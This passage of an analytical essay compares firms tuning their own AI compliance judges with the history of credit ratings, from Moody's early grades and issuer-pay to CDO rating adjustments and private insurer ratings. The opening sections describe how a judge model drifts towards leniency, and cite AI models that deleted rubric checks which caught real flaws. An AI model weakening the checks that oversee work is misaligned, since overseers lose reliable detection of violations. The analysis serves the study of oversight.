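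The same costs determine where a self-interested firm would set its threshold. If the judge's score is a reliable probability that a case is a violation, and a flag always prevents the violation, the firm gains from flagging a case when the score exceeds c/(qF). With a 5 per cent chance of discovery, that threshold is 20 per cent. Someone who counted the $10,000 of harm to customers instead of the firm's own expected loss would flag anything above 5 per cent.

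### Drift without intent

To loosen a judge deliberately, someone has to make a calculation like this, or at least sense how it would come out. But a firm can arrive at the same lenient judge through a series of sensible corrections. Its staff review the first judge's 135 flags and find 45 false alarms, many of which have delayed a colleague's campaign. Nobody rechecks the 10 false passes, so the corrections used in the next round of training include 45 examples that teach the judge to be more lenient and none that teach it to catch what it missed. If the firm also treats every unchallenged pass as correct, it adds the 10 missed violations to the training data as examples of compliance, and after the retuning it would add 40.

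Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases ever receive a correct answer. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where if a judge refuses to release a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have failed to return. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a medical test's accuracy can go wrong in the same way if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing and content moderation among the other fields where the problem occurs.

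The error can be large. If outsiders discover one of the retuned judge's 40 false passes, the firm knows of 61 violations, 60 of which the judge caught, and would calculate a catch rate of 98 per cent when the true rate is 60 per cent. The judge's own confidence scores wouldn't reveal the mistake because, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), nobody can assess the accuracy of humans or machines on cases that never get a label. Learning theorists study a simplified version of this problem called apple tasting, named after someone who can find out whether an apple is good only by biting it. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner gets no feedback when it gives one of its two possible answers. For a compliance model that answer is a pass, so the firm can learn about the model's misses only from outsiders or by checking some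 of the cases the model passed.

Revising a judge's rubric can make it stricter as well as more lenient. When Asgari and colleagues had AI models revise a handwritten rubric without any labelled cases, the models added requirements until, in the worst runs, the share of sound reports that passed fell from 97 per cent to 6. Starting from a rubric that human labels had improved, one model deleted what it called "the vague completeness check". The share of unexpected omissions that the judge caught then fell from 100 per cent to 25 in one run and 8 in another. In a firm, the added requirements would bury staff in false alarms, and they would soon reverse the change. Deleting a check would mean fewer alarms, and staff might not notice that anything was wrong. Over many revisions, the lenient changes are therefore probably the ones that survive.

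Deliberate loosening and drift call for different remedies. A higher penalty gives a firm less reason to loosen its judge on purpose, but does little when staff don't know that false passes are rising. Some firms will suspect a problem and prefer not to look, since a record of known misses could hurt them in court. A person's stated reason for a change doesn't establish whether the loosening is deliberate. One request that *FinGuard* identified as a violation, and general-purpose models missed, came from someone who denied trying to bypass compliance and said they just wanted the system to recognise real risks more "intelligently".

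### Good reasons to tune

An honest compliance officer might make the same request, and would often be right. The untuned model in *CTRAG* marked companies as non-compliant when a cloud provider met a requirement on their behalf, although human analysts accepted this arrangement. Adding worked examples to the model's instructions helped it handle such cases. When Guo and colleagues tried their system on a second bank, 50 of that bank's own examples raised the system's F1 score on complete gaps from 78.4 to 82.7.

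Generic judges can also be too strict and too lenient at once. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on simulated customer service calls with planted violations. GPT-5 sometimes demanded word-for-word phrasing where the guideline allowed a paraphrase, yet accepted an agent who kept talking instead of transferring the caller to a human. The team then fine-tuned a small model on 1,400 examples from airline calls. On healthcare calls, which were not part of its training, it caught 89 per cent of violations, up from 26 per cent before tuning, and passed 87 per cent of compliant replies under the right guideline, up from 49 per cent. Tuning reduced both kinds of error, using labels that came from the planted violations and not from anyone with a stake in the verdicts.

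Too many alarms can cause reviewers to miss violations. If only 10 of 10,000 communications break a rule, the first judge in the illustration produces 9 correct flags and about 500 false alarms, and few reviewers would read the five-hundredth as carefully as the first. Cybersecurity teams have long faced this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one large operation, only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Overloaded analysts resort to blanket suppression rules and skim for high severity scores, which creates gaps that attackers can exploit. Automated filters can also miss attacks. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a language model removed 90 per cent of the false alarms it received, along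 with 31 to 44 per cent of the real attacks.

Firms don't always choose leniency. The bank that tested Guo and colleagues' system chose a threshold that missed fewer gaps, even though it raised false alerts from 1.3 to 3.7 a day. Its analysts lost confidence in the system after a single missed gap. They could see such misses because the bank continued its manual review alongside the system. Over four months, the system found 1,127 real gaps, and the manual review found 47 that the system had missed. A firm that replaced manual review with a model would lose this check at the point when the model's errors mattered more.

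### Telling improvement from loosening

A better judge reduces false alarms without letting more violations through. In the illustration, it might still catch 90 violations while wrongly flagging only 9 compliant cases, giving 99 flags and 98.1 per cent accuracy. Loosening the judge also reduces the number of flags, which is why *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) recommends reading the alert load together with the rate of missed attacks. For a compliance model, that means reporting the rates of false alarms and missed violations for the old and new versions on the same held-out test set.

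If both versions return scores, a tester can also raise the old version's threshold until it wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant cases, as the retuned judge does. If the old version then catches 60 per cent of violations, also matching the retuned judge, the retuning has only raised the threshold, without making the judge any better at telling violations from compliant cases.

Individual changes to the rubric can also be revealing. Asgari and colleagues found that of the 186 checks AI models deleted during revision, 78 had caught a flaw that every other check missed, and only 2 had contributed to failing a sound report. A clean-up that removed the causes of false alarms would show the opposite pattern. A legitimate change should also come with a reason, such as the cloud provider's compliance, that an outsider could test against the rule.

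All these comparisons depend on the labels. Suppose the firm reclassifies as compliant the 30 additional violations that the retuned judge missed, on the grounds that they were borderline. The test set now has 70 labelled violations, of which the judge catches 60. It has 10 false passes, 9 false alarms and an accuracy of 98.1 per cent, the same figures as the better judge, although neither the judge nor the firm's conduct has changed. To detect this, someone independent of the firm would have to label the test cases, including a sample of those the judge passed.

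## Bond ratings before and after issuers began to pay

For most of the twentieth century, investors paid for bond ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) then began charging corporate issuers instead, four years apart. In between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but one charged issuers while the other still charged investors. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of who pays from everything else affecting bonds at the time.

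### From subscribers to issuers

John Moody published the first letter grades for corporate bonds in 1909, in a book on railway bonds that he sold to investors. The railways paid him nothing and no regulation mentioned his grades, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) finds that investors acted on them. When Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield (the annual return a buyer gets at the current price) rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed for the bonds he rated, which suggests that ordinary investors had become better informed. Moody worked largely from published accounts, so investors evidently valued a simple grade even without private information or legal force behind it.

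Ratings became part of US bank regulation in 1936, when a regulator told banks to buy only bonds that "recognized rating manuals" listed as investment grade, the upper part of the scale. The agencies were still tiny. Moody's never had more than four staff between 1920 and 1935, according to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (Smith and Wright, 2021). The agencies began charging issuers in steps from 1968. Moody's began charging them for corporate ratings in October 1970, and S&P did so in July 1974.

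Historians disagree about why the agencies began charging issuers. A common explanation, described in the magazine Financial History (2015), is that photocopying let investors get the grades without buying the ratings books. But photocopying affected both agencies, so it doesn't explain why S&P waited four years longer. Another explanation is demand from issuers. The Penn Central railway went bankrupt in 1970 after a long period with few large corporate defaults, and issuers may have become more willing to pay to reassure nervous investors. That could have helped the new charges last, though the agencies had started introducing them two years earlier. A third explanation is regulation, which gave issuers good reason to pay for access to regulated buyers, but the banking rule was more than thirty years old by then.

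Penn Central's bankruptcy also raised the question of the agencies' liability. Some staff at Moody's knew by 1969 that the railway might soon fail, yet the division that rated its short-term debt kept the grade at "prime" until three weeks before it did. A 1972 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) criticised employees by name. Fear of blame might have given S&P a reason to want more money for analysts, but the report came too late to explain the switch at Moody's.

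S&P's reason for starting to charge issuers affects how much the switch can teach us about the effect of fees on ratings. If S&P was only trying to stop people copying its books, a later change in its ratings probably came from the new fees. If it wanted money to pay for new rating methods, the fees and the methods arrived together, and their effects are hard to separate.

The SEC changed its own rules at about the same time, which complicates matters further. In November 1973 it proposed basing the amount of capital that brokers had to hold against some securities on ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies, and it adopted the rule in June 1975. Smith and Wright found in the SEC's archives that some officials distrusted the ratings and preferred to use market prices. The final rule required ratings from two agencies instead of the one required in the draft, possibly as a check on inflated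 ratings.

### What happened when S&P switched

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. For each bond, they compared S&P's rating with the rating Moody's gave the same bond, and then compared the gap before and after July 1974:

effect of the switch = (S&P − Moody's, after) − (S&P − Moody's, before)

If the economy improved or safer companies started to borrow, both agencies' ratings should have risen. The subtraction removes that shared rise and leaves any change specific to one agency.

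While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category, and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise lowered the issuer's yield by roughly 10 basis points and saved it $51,000 a year, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

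S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a higher expected fee or an issuer of lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain from a higher rating. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because a general change of method at S&P should have affected other bonds too.

The comparison removes any effect that the SEC's rule had on both agencies alike, but not the effect of extra analysts whom S&P may have hired with its new income. The sample starts in 1971, so it also can't show whether the gap before 1974 arose because Moody's loosened its standards in 1970 or was already there.

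### More lenient or better informed?

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) examines the same switches and reaches a conclusion much more favorable to issuer-pay. Bonsall argues that a contract between agency and issuer improves the flow of nonpublic information. After the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings predicted default more accurately and promptly, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. In Bonsall's view, the higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found were more informative and deserved.

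Both studies can be right, because an assessor can become more lenient and more accurate at once. Suppose an agency scores bonds out of 100, and each score is the bond's true quality plus a bias plus a random error. The average squared error is then

bias² + (standard deviation of the random error)²

An agency that investors pay might have no bias and errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, for an average squared error of 100. An agency that issuers pay might add 2 points to every score but, with better information, cut the standard deviation to 6. Its average squared error would be 4 + 36 = 40, so its scores would be closer to the truth on average despite the upward bias.

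An investor who knew about the 2-point bias could subtract it, but a fixed regulatory cut-off doesn't adjust for it. A bond that deserved 59 would get 61 on average, enough to clear a cut-off of 60. The bias is also harder to correct if it depends on the fee. Two equally risky bonds could then get different grades because one issuer paid more, and the ratings would rank bonds by risk less accurately unless the new information outweighed this effect.

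The evidence about weaker issuers makes it hard to separate the two accounts. These issuers had more to gain from leniency, but private information may also have mattered more for them because their survival was in greater doubt. The link with fees fits leniency better, although a larger fee may have paid for more analysis. However, Bonsall tested ratings against defaults, whereas Jiang and colleagues tested S&P against a competitor that issuers were already paying. Issuer-pays most likely brought in both useful information and some leniency.

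A firm that tunes its own compliance model could produce the same mixture of accuracy and leniency. The firm knows its products better than an outsider does, so its model may make fewer errors overall but still be too lenient about the products that earn the most.

### Competition for issuers' fees

Once issuers paid, an agency could lose income by being stricter than its competitors. For a long time, agencies had few competitors. According to a Mercatus Center history, the SEC recognised only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the field to Moody's, S&P and the smaller Fitch by the end of 2000. But Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

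Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, asked whether the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave changed more in industries where Fitch's share grew more, after allowing for differences between years and between industries. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air and water transport, trucking and pipelines.

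They found that ratings rose with Fitch's share. When its share rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), companies' ratings rose by 0.19 steps, equivalent to a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. When they compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its accounts, the figure fell to about one in nine. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more reason to care about their rating.

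The ratings also became less informative. Becker and Milbourn compared industries and years at the 25th percentile of Fitch's share (13 per cent) with those at the 75th (31 per cent). The relationship between ratings and bond yields was a third weaker at the higher share. The ability to predict default fell too:

| Fitch's share of ratings | Speculative-grade against investment-grade default risk | B+ against BBB default risk |
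|---|---|---|
| Low (25th percentile) | 7.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Median | 4.7 times | 2.1 times |
| High (75th percentile) | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

Speculative grade means any rating below investment grade, and the risk is that of default within three years. The large fall from 7.7 to 2.2 probably makes the result look firmer than it is, because it comes from a regression that doesn't control for year or industry and a sample with fewer than 200 defaults. When Becker and Milbourn controlled for both, and for data from the companies' accounts, ratings still lost almost two-thirds of their predictive power between low and high competition. When they let the link between ratings and default vary by year and industry, the result was only marginally significant.

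Rating shopping is an unlikely cause. Moody's and S&P rated essentially every public corporate bond in the US whether or not the issuer paid, so an issuer couldn't suppress a rating it disliked. Becker and Milbourn think competition made the agencies care less about their reputations because, as in Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency that shares the market has less future income to lose.

Becker and Milbourn considered whether the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings arose because Fitch grew where ratings were already rising or default was harder to predict. They found no sign that it gained more in booming industries, and accounting figures predicted default just as well where its share was high. When they replaced its actual share with one projected from its 1995 position, which later events couldn't have influenced, the estimated effect on ratings became larger. The effect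 remains in dispute because *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved industry effects.

Competition doesn't seem to harm every kind of assessment. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found the quality of insurers' ratings improved when S&P entered a market that A.M. Best had dominated. They also cite research that found competition improved the forecasts of equity analysts, whom investors pay indirectly. An analyst's short-term forecast soon proves right or wrong, whereas a company may not have to repay a bond for ten or twenty years. A compliance verdict is more like a bond rating in this respect if nobody rechecks the cases that pass.

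### Moody's after its flotation

An assessor's owners can add to the pressure for revenue. Moody's belonged to the information company Dun & Bradstreet, which spun it off as a publicly traded company in October 2000. S&P remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill. Issuers paid both agencies throughout, so comparing the two before and after the spin-off examines a change in ownership without a change in who pays.

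Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou compared Moody's and S&P's first ratings of 8,505 new corporate bonds in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?* From 1995 to 1999, Moody's was stricter than S&P by an average of 0.302 notches, where a notch is one step on a 21-step scale, such as from A to A+. From 2001 to 2005, it was more lenient than S&P by an average of 0.286 notches. This was a shift of 0.588 notches relative to S&P, whose ratings did not change significantly once the researchers controlled for the features of each bond and issuer.

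Kedia and colleagues estimate that a shift of this size lowered yields by 13 basis points. On an average bond of $200 million, that would save the issuer $260,000 a year. Becker and Milbourn report that in 2008 S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 4.25 basis points of the amount borrowed. At that rate, the saving would cover the initial fee in about four months.

The change was greatest where Moody's had the most business at stake. It became especially favourable to large bond issuers and to companies that also sold many securities backed by pools of mortgages and other loans, a fast-growing source of rating fees. It also eased its standards more for companies that looked close to deserving a higher grade from S&P, and in industries where Fitch was strong.

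These higher ratings didn't predict defaults better. Before the flotation, disagreements between the agencies were unrelated to which outstanding bonds defaulted over the next two years. Afterwards, the bonds that Moody's rated more favourably than S&P did were more likely to default. Bonsall found the opposite for the 1970s, when issuers had just begun to pay. A plausible explanation is that the earlier switch gave agencies a new source of information, whereas the flotation gave Moody's a stronger reason to please issuers who were already paying it.

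Kedia and colleagues tested several other explanations. Moody's considers how much creditors recover after a default, but recovery rates were about the same in both periods. The shift also appeared in industries where Fitch had gained little, and when only 1999 and 2001 were compared. Dun & Bradstreet had been splitting off businesses since 1996, so it is less likely to have taken Moody's public in response to a change in the ratings market. Still, Moody's went public only once, and something else specific to the company may have changed around the same time.

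Former employees told a congressional inquiry that the culture had changed. One, Mark Froeba, testified that compliant analysts got better reviews, bonuses and promotions. Raymond McDaniel, who became chief executive in 2005, said he had seen no particular difference. The evidence on pay is mixed. The first chief executive's shareholding more than doubled in two years, from 178,266 to 396,303 shares, so he had more to gain from a rising share price. But executives already had revenue targets under Dun & Bradstreet, and Kedia and colleagues found little evidence that share options became a larger part of pay.

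### Limits of the ratings record

Comparing agencies can show which one became more lenient and for which clients, but not how accurate either one's ratings were. After July 1974 Moody's and S&P ratings agreed on average, which could mean that both were accurate or that both were inflated by the same amount. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that their results have the same limitation, since they measure Moody's only relative to S&P. S&P was hardly a fixed benchmark, and in 2013 the US Justice Department sued it for allegedly ignoring its own standards when rating mortgage bonds.

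Measuring rating inflation in absolute terms would require knowing each bond's true risk of default, which nobody observes. A single bond's outcome reveals little, because bonds with a 1 per cent risk and bonds with a 2 per cent risk both usually survive. Researchers can compare default rates across many bonds, but the rates for neighbouring high ratings are so close that the comparison needs a very large sample. In figures from Moody's that Kedia and colleagues quote, 0.762 per cent of bonds rated A2 defaulted over seven years, against 0.596 per cent of those rated A1, one notch higher. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 38,000 bonds in each grade to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, assuming defaults were independent. It would need more in practice because defaults cluster in recessions.

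Compliance verdicts are easier to check than bond ratings in that no one has to wait years for an outcome. An outsider can compare an old advertisement with the rule that applied to it and decide whether the judge should have passed it. The answer may be debatable where the rule is vague, and the check is possible only if the firm kept the advertisement.

A database of ratings also does not record anyone's motives. An analyst who gave in to a client would have entered the same grade as one whom the client had convinced.

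## Ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs before the 2008 crisis

Researchers can check an agency's ratings of the mortgage-related securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008 against its own standard as well as a rival's ratings. Each rating began with a formal model, so researchers can compare the rating the model supported with the one the agency gave. This makes the episode the closest precedent in the ratings record for a firm that uses an AI model to judge its own compliance.

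### How a pool of risky debt became AAA

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from a pool of home loans. Its issuer divides the claims on the pool into layers called tranches. The bottom tranche absorbs the first losses, and the top one loses money only after losses have wiped out all the tranches below it. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) applies the same structure to a pool of bonds or corporate loans, or to the lower tranches of mortgage securities.

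The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010) gives a small example. A CDO holds two $1 bonds, each with an even chance of default, and sells a senior and a junior tranche of $1 each. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default. The chance of this is 25 per cent if defaults are independent. If the bonds always default together, it is 50 per cent, and the senior tranche is no safer than either bond. A senior tranche's rating therefore depends heavily on the assumed correlation between defaults, which nobody can observe directly.

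A new CDO has no accounts or history for an analyst to study, as a company does, and the risk to its top tranche depends on how many of its assets fail together, so the agencies relied on simulation. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009) describes the procedure. The agency entered the assets' credit quality, maturities and correlations into a model, which produced a range of possible losses for the pool. Each agency also tolerated a certain failure rate for AAA, such as Fitch's 0.08 per cent over seven years. The agency then used the model to find the loss that the pool's losses had only that probability of exceeding. If this was 30 per cent of the pool, the top 70 per cent of the CDO could be rated AAA.

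A second simulation, usually run by the bank arranging the deal, tested whether the pool's cash would still reach the tranche under bad conditions. Finally, a committee set the rating and could depart from the model's result. In Griffin and Tang's sample, 84 per cent of rated CDO debt by value was AAA, compared with 12 per cent of corporate bonds.

### When staff overruled the model

Griffin and Tang collected one rating agency's model outputs for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Their later work identifies the agency as S&P. In their 2009 working paper, an average of 63.4 per cent of each CDO qualified for a AAA rating under the model, but the agency rated 75.5 per cent AAA. The 12.1-point difference is about $60 million of extra AAA debt on a $500 million deal. It also reduced the cushion below the AAA investors from 36.6 to 24.5 per cent of the deal.

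Staff adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84 per cent of cases. The average adjustment was smallest in 2003 and 2004, then grew every year, reaching 18.2 points in 2007. The published article, Griffin and Tang (2012), also reports that the adjustments produced increasingly large AAA tranches.

An agency can have good reasons to depart from its model. The agencies said they also considered factors such as the manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency cash, but these three explained almost none of the variation in adjustments. The AAA share calculated by the model explained about half. In the fifth of CDOs where that share was lowest, it was 42.6 per cent, and staff added another 26.8 percentage points. Where it was highest, staff added almost nothing.

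Staff might have made the adjustments to give issuers what the model had not, or to correct an erratic model. If they were correcting the model, CDOs with large adjustments should have held up as well as the others, but they did worse. In the working paper's estimates, an adjustment 10 points larger raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by 21 to 38 per cent, depending on the controls. Griffin and Tang can't rule out that some unmeasured feature of the deals explains this, but it would have to be one that justified a higher rating at issue and still went with worse results later.

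The counterpart in a compliance department is a manager who releases an advertisement that the judge model has flagged. The flag still stays on file, and similar records allowed Griffin and Tang to measure this kind of leniency in CDO ratings years later.

### Looser assumptions in the same model

Staff can change a model's result without overruling it, by changing its inputs. S&P published the failure rate it tolerated for AAA, but Griffin and Tang found that it had applied that rate to only about 1 per cent of the CDOs issued before April 2007. For more than nine in ten, it had used a laxer rate that met only its published standard for AA, two notches lower. Around 1 April 2007, S&P began applying the published rate to new deals but kept the laxer rate for older ones. Griffin and Tang searched for an announcement of the change and found none.

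This discrepancy added only 2.7 points to the average AAA tranche. The agency used stricter rates than it published for tranches rated BBB or lower, but those made up just 5 per cent of rated CDO debt. S&P also relaxed the cash-flow test in June 2006. Until then, a AAA tranche had to survive the worst of the simulated scenarios. Afterwards, it had to survive only the fifth percentile, so with 64 scenarios, for example, the test ignored roughly the worst three.

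A companion study, Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), compares how two departments of the same agency assessed 355 CDOs. The ratings department dealt with the banks and issued the first rating, and the surveillance department monitored the CDO afterwards. Both used the same model, and their assessments of each CDO were made within 180 days of each other. The surveillance department assumed about 15 per cent more correlation and judged the assets' quality to be a third of a notch lower on average. Its assumptions raised the loss that a AAA tranche had to withstand by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 32.5 per cent of the pool.

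Many deals had little room for even this seemingly small change. With the surveillance department's figures, 19.7 per cent of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test, and the agency seems not to have acted on the warning. The extra correlation also predicted later downgrades, although the lower asset quality did not. Griffin and Tang considered whether changes in the pools between the two assessments explained the gap. It remained for CDOs whose managers had already bought all or nearly all of the assets, and it was large even before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007.

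A firm does the same to a judge model when it raises the threshold or softens "must not" to "should avoid" in the policy. This is harder to detect than an override because the model's recorded output matches the verdict. Griffin and Tang could detect it in CDO ratings only because a second department had run the same model with less at stake.

### Deals built to pass

Issuers could also get a better rating without help from agency staff. The agencies gave CDO arrangers free access to their rating software, so the arrangers often knew the likely rating before they asked for one.

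Arrangers could also exploit what the model ignored. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's based the default rates for a CDO's assets on those assets' ratings. Two BBB mortgage bonds of the same type would count as equally safe, even if one paid more interest because investors considered it riskier. An arranger who always chose the higher-paying bond would make the pool riskier without changing the model's result. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012) suggests that something like this happened, since it finds that securities placed in CDOs did far worse than others with the same initial rating. The practice may have continued after the crisis. In a study of CDOs backed by corporate loans, Griffin and Nickerson (2020) found that managers traded in ways that made their portfolios look safer by the agencies' criteria.

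Errors in rating the mortgage securities carried over into the ratings of the CDOs that held them. Moody's eventually downgraded about 80 per cent of the AAA tranches of mortgage securities issued in 2006, but just under 10 per cent of them had failed to repay principal in full by the time of the Commission's report. Over 80 per cent of the AAA tranches of CDOs that held such securities had failed to repay in full. The CDOs had mostly bought lower tranches, which took losses first, and the rating agencies had assumed that those tranches wouldn't all fail together.

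The counterpart for a judge model is a misleading advertisement that the firm redrafts until it passes.

### Shopping or catering

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, ask whether issuers shopped among honest agencies or agencies catered to issuers by matching a more lenient rival. If issuers only shopped, a CDO rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should be safer than a CDO rated AAA by only one of them, because two agencies would have assessed it honestly. The second rating would add little information if the stricter agency had matched its rival.

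Investors trusted the second rating. Among 2,790 CDOs, they demanded about 5 basis points more interest on those rated by only one of the two agencies. Yet the odds of an "event of default" (a serious breach of conditions set out in the prospectus) were 0.37 times as high for these CDOs as for those with both ratings, after allowing for year, asset type and initial interest rate. But only 11 per cent of the deals had a single rating, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the data don't capture.

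More direct evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both Moody's and S&P's assumptions. On the same deal, the agencies' default probabilities differed by an average of 30 per cent and their correlations by 57 per cent. Yet in the larger sample their AAA ratings matched for 96 per cent of the debt by value, although such different assumptions should have produced AAA tranches of different sizes. Adjustments to the model results help explain the match. When Moody's model supported 10 per cent more AAA than S&P's, S&P allowed about 7 per cent more AAA than its own model supported. In the reverse case, Moody's allowed about 3.5 per cent more. Arrangers may have designed deals around Moody's model more often, which would have left S&P needing larger adjustments to match Moody's ratings.

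S&P didn't discuss its assumptions with Moody's, but a banker could tell one agency what the other was prepared to offer. Eric Kolchinsky, who had headed the Moody's group that rated CDOs of this kind in the US, told the inquiry that he had been able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

At both agencies, adjustments towards a rival's view predicted later downgrades. If the agencies had made these adjustments because the rival had noticed something their own models missed, the ratings should have become more accurate. S&P also made larger downgrades to CDOs whose assets it had originally considered riskier than Moody's did. The agencies' first assessments therefore contained useful information that their published ratings left out.

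Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found instead that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, especially if the rating came from S&P, which suggests shopping. But they studied the securities inside CDOs, whereas Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves and followed them through June 2010, more than two years longer. Benmelech and Dlugosz also note that more than 80 per cent of their tranches had two or three ratings, which left less room for shopping. Shopping and catering probably both occurred, and catering depends on the threat of shopping, since an agency has no rival to match if its client can't leave.

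Publishing every opinion solves the problem of ratings shopping among honest agencies. But if the stricter agency has already matched its rival, readers see two identical ratings and learn nothing from the disclosure. Griffin and colleagues therefore want agencies to publish their assumptions, data, fees and discretionary adjustments as well as their ratings.

### How much was honest error?

The agencies said they had made honest mistakes. They admitted assuming too little correlation but attributed this to the historical data. In 2008, S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. Only a few of the more than two million emails the SEC examined were embarrassing.

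Honest error must explain much of the collapse. By July 2009, only 37 per cent of the AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample were intact, and an excess of 12 points can't account for that alone. Benmelech and Dlugosz blame too much reliance on models that neglected how a weak economy causes defaults everywhere at once. Luo and Tang tested a model with a hidden common factor of this sort and found that, with adequate historical data, it would have reduced the amount of AAA debt by 12 per cent on average. Even accurate ratings would have disappointed some investors. *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* (2012) calculates that CDO tranches should have paid much more interest than corporate bonds with the same rating, so the two weren't equally good investments even when the AAA was correct.

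A model that Moody's introduced in 2003 for some less risky mortgages assumed that house prices would rise by about 4 per cent a year on average. A better forecast was available by October 2006, when a separate Moody's subsidiary predicted the first national fall in house prices since the Great Depression. Moody's rating business kept giving AAA ratings to billions of dollars of new mortgage securities and CDOs into the second half of 2007.

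Error alone doesn't explain the pattern of the ratings. Honest mistakes could have made adjustments too large or too small, but there is no obvious reason they would have followed a competitor's leniency, or led the department that dealt with clients to make more favourable assumptions than the one that didn't. The model's errors probably account for most of the losses, but commercial pressure best explains why the agencies usually favoured the issuer when they departed from their models.

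In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) challenges the emphasis on fees. Issuers sold $509 billion of bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) in 2006, but almost none after the end of 2007. S&P then had no new subprime business to win and needed to restore its reputation, yet it was slow to lower its old ratings. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 bonds in a widely followed set of indices would lose principal. S&P still rated a third of them investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, UBS predicted that 257 bonds would lose everything, and all of them eventually did. At the time of the prediction, S&P rated 39 of them investment grade.

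Critics reply that banks might have punished S&P for prompt downgrades by taking away other business. Lucas considers this implausible because the banks needed several agencies to choose from, had already given up on subprime and were publishing gloomy forecasts themselves. He concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill, after decades in which the issuer-pays model had let the agency earn money without being good at analysis.

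Lucas isn't a neutral observer, having worked on CDO research at UBS until 2008 and then at Moody's. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the surveillance department's more accurate assumptions, which suggest that some of S&P's staff could see at least part of the problem. An agency that had defended its ratings in public might also have been reluctant to admit how wrong they were. And slow downgrades in 2008 are weak evidence of why S&P granted the ratings earlier, when fees were plentiful. Still, his evidence shows that removing the prospect of fees doesn't quickly make an assessor accurate. Similarly, a firm that lost its incentive to be lenient would still have a judge model trained while that incentive existed.

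### Private ratings held by insurers

The same questions arise again with private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the party that pays or to a few selected investors. US life insurers are among the largest buyers of debt with such ratings. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, uses ratings to set how much capital an insurer must hold against each bond. A higher rating therefore saves the insurer money even if nobody else sees it.

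The market has grown quickly, mostly through smaller agencies. According to figures from the International Monetary Fund reported by Institutional Investor, the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while specialised firms rated about 7,000 in 2023. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give favourable grades, as *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025) reports. It has also said that private ratings seem "systematically" inflated compared with public ones, according to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*

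The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, examined 109 securities that its staff had graded and that later received private ratings. The private ratings were about three notches higher on average, The Royal Gazette reports. The gap was 3.01 notches at smaller agencies and 1.9 at larger ones, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, and in 17 cases the private rating raised a security from speculative to investment grade. After the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew the study for "further editorial work" and has not published a new version. The comparison shows that the NAIC and the private agencies disagreed, but it can't establish which was right.

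Later defaults are a better test of whether ratings are inflated. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared privately and publicly rated bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. At the same rating, privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default, which suggests their ratings were about one notch too high. Among investment-grade bonds, the difference was 1.3 percentage points, or about three notches. Privately rated bonds also paid 1.26 percentage points more interest, but a substantial part of that compensated investors for holding bonds that were hard to sell, so interest rates alone would exaggerate the inflation.

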